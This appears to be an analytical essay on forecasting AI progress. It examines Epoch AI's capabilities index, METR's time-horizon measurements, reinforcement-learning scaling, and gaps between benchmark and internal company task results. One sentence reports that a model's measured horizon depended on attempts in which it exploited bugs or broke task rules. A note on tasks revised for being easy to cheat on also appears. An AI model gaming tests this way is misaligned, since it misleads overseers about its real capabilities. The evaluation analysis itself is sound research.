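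Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) used a stricter test on four measures of progress: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML, the set of unusual machine-learning problems. The researchers fitted eight kinds of curve to each measure, from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date. They fitted each curve to the data up to a cut-off, measured its error in predicting the next six months, then added one observation and repeated the process. A curve that fits past data without capturing the underlying trend tends to do badly on this test.

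For three of the measures, the best predictor was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models. The reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. On WeirdML, a single straight line predicted best.

The result is better evidence of an acceleration than of its cause or future course. Developers expanded reinforcement learning and inference compute at around the same time, so the data cannot separate their effects. Several curves that keep getting steeper predicted nearly as well as the pair of lines, and extending these curves for several years would give much earlier dates.

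In Epoch AI's latest figures, the frontier score has risen 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for other models. Claude Fable 5 reached 162.5 points in June 2026. A forecaster in June 2024, when Claude 3.5 Sonnet led with 130, could have extended the slower trend and expected that score in November 2029.

The index did not follow the changes in opinion. From June to December 2025, while forecasters were lengthening their timelines, the best score rose from 147.5 to 155.1, a rate of about 15 points a year. It had reached only 156.2 by 5 February 2026, when opinion changed again. 80,000 Hours plausibly suggests that the second change happened because models had become useful enough for many workplaces to adopt them. Steady technical progress can produce a sudden burst of adoption, which people may mistake for faster progress.

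### Whether the gain is temporary

In a forum comment on Epoch AI's result, Popst suggests that the acceleration may be temporary, because companies were scaling up expensive new methods from very low starting points. Popst also notes that the acceleration began at least 18 months before AI could plausibly have sped up the work of AI researchers. If so, it was not the start of a feedback loop in which better AI produces better AI.

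The argument depends on the share of compute that reinforcement learning uses. A small budget can grow much faster than the total, but once it is half the total, its share can at most double. As a simplified example, suppose total training compute grows fourfold a year. Reinforcement learning starts with 0.5% of the total, and its compute grows 40-fold a year until it reaches half. Pretraining gets the rest. Suppose also that a tenfold increase in pretraining compute adds 10 points to the ECI, and a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute adds 5. These numbers are invented, except for the 10 points, which were chosen so that fourfold growth in pretraining alone gives the 6 points a year that Epoch AI measured.

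| Year | Total compute | Reinforcement learning | Share | Points from pretraining | Points from reinforcement learning | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0.5 | 0.5% | – | – | – |
| 1 | 400 | 20 | 5% | 5.8 | 8.0 | 13.8 |
| 2 | 1,600 | 800 | 50% | 3.2 | 8.0 | 11.2 |
| 3 | 6,400 | 3,200 | 50% | 6.0 | 3.0 | 9.0 |

In the third year, the contribution from reinforcement learning falls by more than half. Total progress slows to 9 points a year but stays above the earlier 6, because reinforcement learning still contributes and pretraining no longer loses part of its share. Progress would slow more if total compute grew by only 50% a year, which 80,000 Hours thinks possible from 2029. The same assumptions then give 2.6 points a year.

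The leading companies may already have used up most of the rapid growth in reinforcement learning compute. According to a comment in a forum discussion started by tdko, xAI used similar amounts of compute for pretraining and reinforcement learning on Grok in 2025. Reinforcement learning has since come to use most of the training compute.

The calculation also assumes that every tenfold increase adds the same number of points. OpenAI's experience with o3 supports this over one such increase. Microsoft AI (2026) designed the reinforcement learning for its MAI-Thinking-1 model to keep producing gains of that kind over many thousands of training steps. But there may be a limit to how much reinforcement learning can improve any one pretrained model. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), describes other training methods as mostly "harnessing" an intelligence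 that comes from pretraining. If he is right, returns from reinforcement learning should shrink unless pretrained models keep improving.

Ord is more pessimistic. According to 80,000 Hours, he estimates that reinforcement learning might use compute only a millionth as efficiently as pretraining. A model gets a correction for every token in pretraining, but in reinforcement learning it may reason for hundreds of pages before it receives a single mark, right or wrong. That mark carries at most one bit of information and does not show which step mattered. On this view, another thousandfold increase in compute might bring large gains, but the world does not have enough chips for it.

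But his estimate can't be a measure of benchmark points per unit of compute. o1 scored about 15 points higher than GPT-4o when reinforcement learning used only a tiny share of training compute. Information about how to solve problems seems to raise scores on these tests far more than the same amount of information about which word comes next. Epoch AI's reply, also summarised by 80,000 Hours, is that the data behind the estimate are thin and come from early models such as o1 and o3, and that the algorithms have probably improved since.

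Ord's concern about inference is that developers could afford to go from no thinking time to a minute per question, but not to repeat that increase many times over. Some AI agents already cost about as much per hour as a human software engineer. But prices have fallen quickly. In late 2024, OpenAI spent $4,500 per question to pass ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, and a year later it got the same performance for $11. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls five- to tenfold a year. Reasoning that is too expensive when a model launches may therefore be affordable a year or two later.

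One forecast from early 2026 made the argument testable. Time horizons were then growing about tenfold a year. Under the forecast, growth would slow during 2026, as reinforcement learning took up a sizeable part of compute budgets, and return in 2027 to the older rate of one doubling every seven months.

The ECI, an indirect check, showed no clear slowdown in the first half of 2026. The best score rose from 155.1 on 11 December 2025 to 162.5 on 9 June 2026, again about 15 points a year. No model that Epoch AI lists from the next eight weeks beat that score, and including those weeks lowers the rate to about 12 points a year. Both rates are well above the old trend, but eight months is a short period and each score is uncertain by several points.

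Even if growth has held up, returns from reinforcement learning may have fallen as predicted, with pretraining making up the difference. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's pretraining began to improve again with GPT-5.3, and Cotra and Denain find that its models' loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than before. 80,000 Hours had allowed for something like this in its January episode, saying that each method companies scaled up had eventually given diminishing returns, but that so far they had always found another. A forecaster can therefore be right about the limits of one method and still wrongly predict a slowdown.

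### Greenblatt's update after GPT-5

Greenblatt lengthened his timeline in August 2025 after a disappointing year, cutting his probability from 25% to 15%. At the start of 2025, he had thought it plausible that a large increase in reinforcement learning would bring very fast progress, perhaps raising the time horizon on METR's tasks to eight hours by August. Instead, the horizon had doubled about every 135 days that year, compared with 185 days in 2024 and 210 over the longer record. This was faster than before, but o3 might have provided a one-time boost, with ordinary progress since. He expected the horizon to double about every 170 days over the next two years.

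He thought automation might begin to speed up AI research substantially once models could complete month-long tasks with 80% reliability. At one doubling every 170 days, models would reach that threshold in about four years, in the second half of 2029. Reaching it by the start of 2028, which he gave about a 25% chance, would take a doubling every 96 days.

His median estimate for the time from month-long tasks to full automation of research engineering was about two years, and he expected automation of all AI research between three months and a year and a half after that. Adding the central values gives a date around 2032, which fits the 45% chance he gave to full automation by the start of 2033.

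That later figure had fallen only from 50%, because full automation by 2033 required only steady progress, not the exceptional progress needed for 2029. The year's results also had a partly offsetting effect, since they stayed on or slightly above the trend and made him more confident that fast progress would continue.

A reader objected that Greenblatt was drawing too much from one release, since OpenAI might have designed GPT-5 to be cheap to run instead of as capable as possible. Greenblatt thought GPT-5 probably didn't use a substantially better pretrained model than its predecessors. Loss figures that OpenAI published in 2026 support him, showing little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. But he also took the lack of a better pretrained model as some evidence that OpenAI saw weak returns from more pretraining, and within months the company's pretraining was improving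 faster than it had in years.

### Transfer to work that a program cannot check

Much of the optimism of early 2025 rested on the hope of transfer, that training on mathematics and code would also make models better at work that a program can't mark. There was a good precedent, because when developers had trained models to follow instructions, the skill had spread to almost everything users asked for. If reasoning spread as easily, developers could train on problems that were easy to mark automatically and get general ability with little extra work. Otherwise, they would need separate training, and a way to judge success, for each kind of work.

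80,000 Hours concludes that the hoped-for transfer mostly did not happen. Reasoning models became much better at mathematics, logic and code, but they did not suddenly learn to book a flight or organise an event. A senior employee at an AI company told the podcast that this had lengthened his timeline, because it ruled out one route to unexpectedly fast progress. Models became better at working alone around the end of 2025, which 80,000 Hours attributes to training specifically on such tasks. There is also some evidence of transfer, including o1's improvement at legal reasoning and the similar pace of progress on METR's messier tasks.

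The gains may not even extend to all programming. Epoch AI found no acceleration on WeirdML, where a program can check the answers but a model gets only five attempts to submit working code and has no outside tools. This may be because recent reinforcement learning has not focused on such conditions. Epoch AI could also have missed an acceleration, since only about a year of WeirdML results predate reasoning models. It also warns that its other three measures draw mainly on programming and mathematics, so progress on tasks that are harder to check may not have sped up as much.

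Sales are evidence that the models became more useful in practice. 80,000 Hours describes a study of predictions made at the start of 2025 by forecasters with fairly short timelines. On average they were about right on benchmarks, but they expected the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion, and it reached $30 billion. But revenue does not show what customers used the models for, and programming, where answers are easy to check, is one of the most lucrative uses.

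To test directly whether training on mathematics and code improves a model's other skills, researchers could take two copies of one pretrained model and train only one on those subjects. Experts would then grade legal advice or event plans from both copies without knowing which copy wrote them. Comparing released models such as GPT-4o and o3 is a poor substitute, because developers change several parts of the training at once and the capability indices rely mostly on questions with checkable answers.

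How much the dispute affects a timeline depends on the milestone. AI research involves a lot of programming and many experiments with measurable results, so automating it may require less transfer than automating most professions. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, AI Futures Project, 2026) describes it as plausible that today's pretrained models are already good enough for post-training alone to produce a Superhuman AI Researcher, a system that can do the job of the best human AI researchers faster, and cheaply enough for a company to run many copies. 80,000 Hours is more cautious, because AI companies do much besides software engineering, and even free and instant programming might speed up their research only modestly before they hit another bottleneck. Someone who doubts that reasoning skills transfer can still expect automated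 AI research fairly soon. To expect AGI soon too, they would also have to expect those automated researchers, or human ones, to find a way to train models for work that no program can grade.

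## METR's time horizon and what its extension implies

METR's time horizon, the best-known measure of how much a model can do on its own, expresses ability in hours of human work. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, researchers, engineers and businesspeople constantly repost METR's chart, and the AI Futures Project has called it "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs".

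METR's time horizon is appealing largely because it is measured in human working time. It is much easier to picture a task that takes a month than to say what a model with an ECI of 180 would be able to do. A forecaster who extends the trend to a month or a year of work gets a date that still needs interpreting, even though it seems self-explanatory, because the hours are those of particular people doing particular tasks.

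### From human times to a horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the method with 170 automatically scored tasks from three sources. Sixty-six are single steps that take a software developer between 1 and 30 seconds, such as choosing which of four files is a shell script. Another 97 come from HCAST, a collection of software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks that take from one minute to about 30 hours. The last seven, from RE-Bench, are research engineering problems that take about eight hours each.

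METR then pays skilled people to do the tasks and times them. These people have about five years of relevant experience on average, and they generally get the same instructions as the models. The original study used more than 800 timed attempts, totaling 2,529 hours of work. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length, so if one person needs two hours and another needs eight, the task counts as four hours (√(2 × 8)). If nobody has finished a task in a timed attempt, a researcher estimates its length. One nine-minute task is to find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation. One eight-hour task is to rewrite parts of a program that tests trading strategies so that it runs 30 times faster on a graphics chip.

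Next, METR gives each model a set of tools and several attempts at every task, usually six to eight, and records each attempt as a pass or a fail. Alexander Barry sets out the statistics in a March 2026 note for METR:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t)))

Here t is the time the task takes a human, h is the model's 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Epoch AI uses the same S-shaped curve for the ECI, but with an estimated difficulty in place of the logarithm of human time. For each model, the fit finds the h and β that make the observed passes and failures most likely. Each task in a large family of similar ones gets less weight, so that crossword puzzles, for example, don't dominate the result.

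When t equals h, the chance of success is 50%. Solving the equation for any other success rate p gives the horizon at that rate:

p-horizon = h(1/p − 1)^(1/β)

As an illustration, suppose a model has an h of 27 hours and a β of 0.7. For an 80% success rate, 1/p − 1 is 0.25, and 0.25^(1/0.7) is about 0.138. The 80% horizon is therefore about 3.7 hours. The same curve gives these chances at other lengths:

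| Length of task for a person | Chance that the illustrative model succeeds |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | 91% |
| 3.7 hours | 80% |
| 8 hours | 70% |
| 27 hours | 50% |
| 167 hours | 22% |

The hours in a time horizon measure how difficult a task is. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they finish, so this model would not spend 27 hours on a 27-hour task. The 50% success rate is an average, and a model's chance of success varies from task to task. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that it always solved about a third, never solved another third, and had mixed results only on the rest.

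Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were about a fifth as long as 50% horizons. Their method can't measure horizons at much higher success rates. In the illustration, the formula gives a 99% horizon of a little over two minutes, but METR has too few tasks to test that figure. Thomas Kwa, one of the study's lead authors, estimated in METR's *Notes* in January 2026 that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 very different tasks at each length, almost none of them faulty. This limit matters for forecasts about jobs because some work is only worth automating if the AI succeeds at least 98% of the time.

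### Three sets of tasks

In the March 2025 study, Kwa and colleagues tested 13 models released since 2019. The longest time horizon had doubled about every seven months, reaching about 50 minutes with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They noted that growth might have sped up in 2024.

In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* added 73 tasks, removed 15 and altered 53, mostly because the originals were confusing, easy to cheat on or wrongly scored. This brought the total to 228 tasks, and the number lasting eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR also changed the software that runs the tests, which had only a small effect on the results.

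The doubling time for the whole period since 2019 stayed at 196 days, which METR rounds to seven months. But METR had not rerun GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, so it had to borrow their horizons from the old tasks. From 2023 onwards, where it had results from both versions, the doubling time fell from 165 days to 131. From 2024 onwards it fell from 109 days to 89. Most of the models were the same in both versions, so these differences come largely from the tasks:

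| Model | Horizon on the original tasks | Horizon on version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, version of November 2023 | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes |
| o3 | 94 minutes | 121 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes |

Between that version of GPT-4 and Opus 4.5, which came out two years later, the time horizon doubled 5.1 times on the original tasks and 6.5 times on the revised ones. METR thinks the added tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, and considers the new suite better overall.

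Models soon exceeded the range that the revised suite could measure too, and in May 2026 METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reported that, on harder tasks, public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours and horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than the earlier ones, as well as some open-ended tasks that require judgement, on which models remain weaker.

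| Tasks and period | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Original tasks, 2019 to early 2025 | about 7 months | 3.3-fold |
| Version 1.1, since 2023 | 4.3 months | 7-fold |
| Version 1.1, since 2024 | 2.9 months | 17-fold |
| Harder tasks, November 2026 | about 3.6 months | 10-fold |

A doubling every four months is close to the rate since 2023 under version 1.1, but Newsroom America reports it as the finding of the original chart.

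Joining results from different task sets into one line can be even more misleading. Claude Opus 4.6 had a measured horizon of about 12 hours on version 1.1 in February 2026, and the best public model had one of 27 hours on the harder tasks in November. A line between those two points implies 1.2 doublings in nine months, or one about every eight months, which is slower than the original trend and less than half the pace that METR reports. But progress may not have slowed, because the 12-hour figure was probably too high for statistical reasons, and a new task may be harder for a model than an old one of the same length. A forecaster should take the current horizon and the doubling time from the same set of tasks.

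*METR Time Horizons* forecast in early 2026 that growth would slow as reinforcement learning took up more of the compute budget. As of the November result, horizons are still growing about tenfold a year, as they were then. But the trend line averages over many models, so a recent slowdown would take some time to appear in it.

### Extending the trend to a month and a year

The time until the horizon reaches a threshold is the number of doublings left multiplied by the doubling time. The number of doublings left is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of the threshold to the current horizon. A horizon of 27 hours is log2(167/27), or 2.6, doublings short of a working month (167 hours) and 6.2 doublings short of a working year (2,000 hours).

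The dates in the table below are counted from November 2026. The rows for 80% success start from the illustrative 3.7 hours, with β assumed constant.

| Threshold | Doublings needed | At 3.6 months each | At 7 months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month, 50% success | 2.6 | 9 months (late summer 2027) | 18 months (mid-2028) |
| One month, 80% success | 5.5 | 20 months (mid-2028) | 38 months (early 2030) |
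| One year, 50% success | 6.2 | 22 months (autumn 2028) | 43 months (mid-2030) |
| One year, 80% success | 9.1 | 33 months (summer 2029) | 63 months (early 2032) |

Suppose one forecaster equates the milestone with month-long tasks at 50% success and expects the recent pace to continue, while another requires year-long tasks at 80% and expects the older pace to return. Their dates are more than four years apart, although both start from the same measurement. The time added by a higher threshold is the number of extra doublings multiplied by the doubling time, so going from a month to a year at 50% success adds 13 months at the recent pace and 25 months at the older one.

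An error in the starting point shifts the forecast much less than an error in the slope. If the true horizon is half of what METR measured, every projected date is later by one doubling time, which is 3.6 or 7 months depending on the trend used. Kwa therefore treats the long-run slope, and the date it gives for month-long tasks, as the study's most important results, and puts little weight on any single model's horizon.

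The study's extrapolation put the one-month horizon between late 2028 and early 2031, which now looks too late. Starting from a 27-hour horizon, models would reach one month in mid-2028 even if growth immediately slowed back to a doubling every seven months. At the current pace, they would reach it around late 2027.

A shorter-term forecast went wrong in the same direction. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who wrote the Biological Anchors report and now works at METR, predicted the longest time horizon that models would have at the end of the year. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) explains that the trend from 2019 to 2025 pointed to a little under 20 hours. She raised her median to 24 hours because recent growth might have been faster, and gave a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40. Weeks later, METR estimated Opus 4.6's horizon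 at about 12 hours, up from about five for the best model at the time of her forecast. Cotra then guessed that models would pass 100 hours by the end of the year on the same sorts of software tasks, if METR could still measure it. The 27-hour figure from November is close to her first median, but it comes from harder tasks, so we can't use it to tell which guess was better.

Inferring AGI from a time horizon requires a further assumption. *METR Time Horizons* derives a median of three years to AGI from the faster growth rate. Three years of growth at tenfold a year would take Opus 4.5's horizon from 320 minutes to about 5,300 hours, or more than two and a half working years. At threefold a year, it would reach 144 hours, less than a working month. Depending on how soon the expected slowdown came, AI at the end of those three years could therefore handle about a month's work or more than two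 years' work.

### Why the intervals are so wide

METR has little data on how long people take to complete long tasks. People had successfully completed only 5 of the 31 longest tasks in version 1.1 under timed conditions, and researchers estimated the lengths of the others. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that most human times in the November suite are also estimates.

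As models' time horizons approach the length of the longest tasks available, there are few failures from which to estimate the 50% point. METR's 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, a range of 3.6 doublings, or about 13 months of progress at the recent pace. METR calculates these intervals by repeatedly drawing random samples of task families, tasks and attempts, and refitting the curve to each sample. If a sample contains few of the long tasks on which a model failed, the estimated horizon rises sharply. Barry considers the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty in the results.

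The horizon estimates also depend on the shape of the fitted curve. A logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so a few careless failures there flatten the fitted curve and raise the predicted success rate on long tasks. In one test, Barry changed all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes into successes. Although this improved the model's record, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon nearly doubled to over two hours. Fitting other reasonable curves lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35%. METR had also made a mistake that flattened the curves, and correcting it in March 2026 lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%.

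A few tasks can have a similar effect. About 15% of the suite is public, and when Barry left those tasks out, Opus 4.6's horizon dropped from 11 hours and 59 minutes to 7 hours and 11 minutes. Almost all of the drop came from four RE-Bench problems where it did much better than Opus 4.5. A company could train on public problems, but Anthropic told METR that it had not, and Opus 4.6 does well on similar problems elsewhere.

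METR's figures for how long tasks take humans also contain errors. Barry estimates that 80% of individual timings fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates within a factor of four. With data this noisy, METR probably overestimated the lengths of the tasks it lists as longest, which inflates the horizons of the strongest models. Adjusting for this might lower Opus 4.6's 50% horizon by 25% to 40%, though Barry stresses that his adjustment method is very uncertain.

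Counting failed human attempts, by contrast, would raise METR's time horizons. METR leaves them out when it calculates a task's length, partly because people often fail for reasons that have little to do with difficulty. But when someone gives up after six hours, that is some evidence that the task takes longer than six hours. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that accounting for failures raised horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would change horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Yet the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, because multiplying all horizons by the same number doesn't affect how quickly they double.

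The measured growth rate may be too low if METR gave the hardest tasks to its best people. They would finish those tasks faster than the people who did the easier ones would have, so the tasks would look shorter and the strongest models' horizons would be underestimated. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data from METR.

Even a perfectly measured slope would not show that each doubling of the time horizon is an equal step in ability, which is Lewis's objection to nearly every measure of AI progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, supports the objection by using results from 26 models on 228 tasks to replace METR's straight-line relation between difficulty and the logarithm of human time with a flexible curve. The curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a half-hour task is hardly more difficult for a model than a two-minute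 one. Extending the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

The best models crossed that flat stretch between 2023 and early 2025, so part of the apparent acceleration of 2024 may have come from that stretch being easier to cross. That cannot explain the pace since then. The best horizon rose from about an hour with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025 to about 12 hours with Opus 4.6 a year later, doubling every 3.3 months over a range where Fithian's curve is close to a straight line. The 12-hour figure is noisy, so that rate is uncertain, but even a 6-hour horizon would imply a doubling about every 4.6 months, still faster than the original trend.

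Cheating has become another source of error. METR (2026) found that its measurement of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it treated attempts in which the model exploited bugs or broke a task's rules.

### What an hour of METR's tasks represents

METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and a definite test of success. The people who did them were new to each problem. METR compares these people to new hires or freelancers, who lack a regular employee's accumulated knowledge of a project. When Kwa and colleagues had outside contractors work on problems from METR's own software, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as its maintainers.

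If that ratio held generally, a task that takes a newcomer 27 hours would take an experienced employee 1.5 to 5.4 hours. A forecaster who wants AI that can do a month of the employee's work would need to wait another 2.3 to 4.2 doublings after the one-month threshold in the table. That adds 8 to 15 months at the recent pace, or 16 to 29 months at the older one. The ratio comes from a small set of problems, so the exact delay is unreliable, but few of the measurement errors would shift the forecast as much.

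Real work is also messier than the tasks. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 features of messiness, such as limited resources or surroundings that change during the task. Models did worse on messier tasks of the same length. If they keep improving at a similar pace on messy and tidy tasks, messiness delays the forecast date without changing the slope of the trend. But even the messiest tasks in the study were fairly tidy compared with office work, and Kwa and colleagues did not rule out much slower progress on the full range of a software engineer's work. AI companies' records of what their own employees ask models to do provide a more direct check.

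Horizons also differ greatly between kinds of work, although METR found similar exponential trends in fields other than software. According to Kwa, horizons for mathematics were close to those for software, while horizons for using a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because models processed images poorly. If both horizons grow at the same rate, this kind of computer use lags software by 5.3 to 6.6 doublings, or 19 to 24 months at the recent pace. AGI has to do nearly all cognitive work, so its date depends on the fields where models are furthest behind, and a software horizon gives only an early bound. This problem affects forecasts of automated programming less.

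Kwa adds that doubling a model's horizon does not double the amount of work it can take over. A better model may need a person's help half as often, but its remaining failures are likely to be more complicated and take longer to fix. Working out how much time a model saves would require records of how long people spend writing instructions, waiting, checking results and doing the rest themselves.

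It is unclear what a time horizon of a month or more means. People seldom work for a month without talking to anyone, but every task in METR's suite can be done that way. Kwa asks whether an AI with a three-year horizon could finish a three-year project with the usual feedback from a manager, or with no feedback at all. METR's tasks can't be used to test this because they involve no back-and-forth with people. Stringing together short tasks doesn't make a long one, because METR counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. In a year-long task, later steps must depend on what the worker learned from earlier ones, and timing one person on it would take METR a year.

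### The case for growth faster than exponential

An exponential trend gives a finite horizon at every date. Some forecasters think this trend must eventually fail because AGI would match skilled people on tasks of any length, including projects that take years, so its horizon would be infinite. For the horizon to grow from 27 hours to infinity by any particular date, growth has to become faster than exponential, with each doubling taking less time than the one before.

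One reason to expect the time horizon to double faster as it grows is that longer tasks may not keep requiring new skills. A worker who can plan, notice mistakes and recover from them over six months may need few new skills to do the same over a year, whereas going from one-minute to two-minute tasks could require new ones. Each doubling would then require a smaller improvement in the model than the last. AI that speeds up AI research could shorten the doubling time further.

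The argument works best if AI is compared with people, because people fail at long tasks too. In the original study, 286 of 558 timed human attempts on the longer tasks succeeded. Some of the failures had little to do with difficulty. But if people's success rates also fall as tasks get longer, an AI could match them at every length and still have a finite 50% horizon on METR's scale. The horizon that corresponds to AGI might then be very long but finite, and ordinary exponential growth would reach it.

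If growth speeds up, small differences in the rate of speedup have large effects. Suppose the next doubling takes 3.6 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. Infinitely many doublings would then fit into 36 months (3.6/0.1).

| Reduction in time per doubling | One-month horizon | One-year horizon | Unlimited horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 months | 22 months | never |
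| 5% | 9 months | 20 months | 6 years |
| 10% | 9 months | 17 months | 3 years |

All three assumptions give about the same date for a one-month horizon, and their dates for a one-year horizon differ by less than the uncertainty in the measurements. But their forecasts for an unlimited horizon range from three years to never. Evidence from the next year or so would therefore do little to show which assumption is right.

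Past data don't show whether doubling times are steadily shortening, either. In the March 2025 study, an exponential curve fitted the data much better than a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date. Horizons have grown faster since then, but a single lasting speedup when reasoning models arrived would explain this about as well as steadily shortening doubling times. Epoch AI's comparison of curves was similarly inconclusive.

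Kwa accepts that there is a good argument for an infinite time horizon at AGI, and so for faster-than-exponential growth eventually. But he is cautious about using this in forecasts, because there is so little data on how quickly the doubling times would shorten. He points out that changing the one number that controls this in the AI Futures Project's forecasting model can move the predicted date of the first Automated Coder from 2028 to 2050.

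## Benchmark tasks against real work inside OpenAI and Google

In October 2026, OpenAI's agents finished 46% of the jobs from its researchers that would take a person two to four hours. Among METR's harder benchmark tasks, the best public models had about the same success rate on those roughly ten times as long. Most forecasts extend the benchmark figure, so forecasters need to explain the gap and know whether it is growing.

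### What the companies measured

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) uses whatever tasks people in the research organisation gave to coding agents, rather than tasks designed for the study. It counts people who build infrastructure or manage projects as researchers. An AI classifier marks each task as a success or a failure based on evidence of how it turned out. OpenAI groups the tasks by how long it estimates a person would need, and leaves out those with an uncertain outcome. This exclusion probably tilts the sample towards well-defined work, since a vague request is less likely to end in a clear result.

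A second report in November, also called *Research acceleration* (2026) but subtitled "The jagged frontier", brought the figures up to date. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives these rates for tasks that agents completed without anyone stepping in:

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

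Agents achieve more when researchers steer them. In the September data, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one intervention. That helps explain how OpenAI could announce in the same month that it had built an "automated research intern", able to do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company's definition allows for human direction and doesn't specify a success rate.

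The averages combine kinds of work with very different success rates. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference software, which runs finished models. A single horizon for "AI research" blends the two, so it will change if researchers delegate more of one and less of the other.

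Ramez Naam, an author and investor, used figures from the documents Google published with Gemini 4 to estimate that its models complete real internal tasks of about nine minutes at 80% success. In its safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google concludes that AI has not significantly accelerated its research and development from end to end, although AI has begun to automate some components.

### Naam's comparison

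Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that forecasters should stop extending benchmark trends now that companies publish data on real work, which is messier than tasks a program can grade. Naam finds that, at 80% success, benchmarks imply horizons 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's records and 41 times as long as those in Google's. The first version of AI 2027, an influential scenario of very rapid progress, is further off, with ratios of 111 for OpenAI and 114 for Google.

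These ratios are "model-matched", meaning they compare each company's internal results with the benchmark scores of its own models. Naam also makes a harsher comparison with the best model from any company. He puts that model's horizon on 1 September at 26.7 hours, which is 133 times his central estimate for OpenAI and 177 times his central estimate for Google. Those ratios imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google. Faisal reports an adjusted figure of 16 minutes for OpenAI.

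OpenAI's published success rates give nearly the same result. METR's S-shaped curve, drawn through October's two rates, crosses 50% at 2.2 hours and 80% at 16 minutes. This treats every task in a band as if it had the band's middle length (2.8 or 5.7 hours, using geometric means). The 16-minute figure matches Naam's, but the curve has to extend far below two hours to reach it, so it depends heavily on the curve's assumed shape, much more than the 2.2-hour figure does.

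Agents may still be useful for jobs longer than 16 minutes. By October, the median researcher at OpenAI was using $2,400 worth of agents a day at list prices. In a survey of 101 people there, the median respondent would hypothetically have given up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents. Someone who can check the result and easily try again may be happy to delegate a task that agents fail half the time. The 80% figure matters more for a forecast of full automation, where nobody is left to check.

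### From ECI scores to hours

METR has not measured a horizon for every model, so Naam infers the missing ones from ECI scores. A conversion of this kind starts with models that have both measurements and assumes that a fixed number of ECI points doubles the horizon. With GPT-5 as the reference, at 150 points and 214 minutes, it looks like this:

50% horizon = 214 minutes × 2^((C − 150)/k)

C is the model's ECI score and k is the number of points per doubling. When Epoch AI launched the index, k was about 5. At that rate, Claude Fable 5, which scored 162.5, would have a 50% horizon of 20 hours. But o3 scored 147.1, less than three points below GPT-5, and its horizon of 121 minutes was little more than half of GPT-5's. Those two models alone give a k of about 3.5, which raises the estimate for Fable 5 to 42 hours. Two reasonable values of k therefore give estimates that differ by a factor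 of two, even though Fable 5 scored only 12.5 points above GPT-5. Both estimates also exceed 16 hours, beyond which METR considers its older suite unreliable.

The success rate has a larger effect. METR's 80% horizons have been about a fifth as long as its 50% horizons, so the two values for Fable 5 become roughly 4 and 8 hours at 80%. Naam's model-matched ratios imply 6 to 9 hours for the OpenAI and Google models, which is slightly high.

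The 26.7-hour figure is harder to defend. If it is an 80% horizon, as it must be for comparison with internal 80% horizons, the matching 50% horizon would be over 130 hours. METR's longest measurement in November was 27 hours at 50%, on harder tasks. Deriving 26.7 hours at 80% from Fable 5's score would require a k of about 2.4, half of Epoch AI's original figure. If 26.7 hours is instead a 50% horizon, the ratios of 133 and 177 are between horizons at different success rates, and using the same rate for both reduces the ratios to about 27 and 35.

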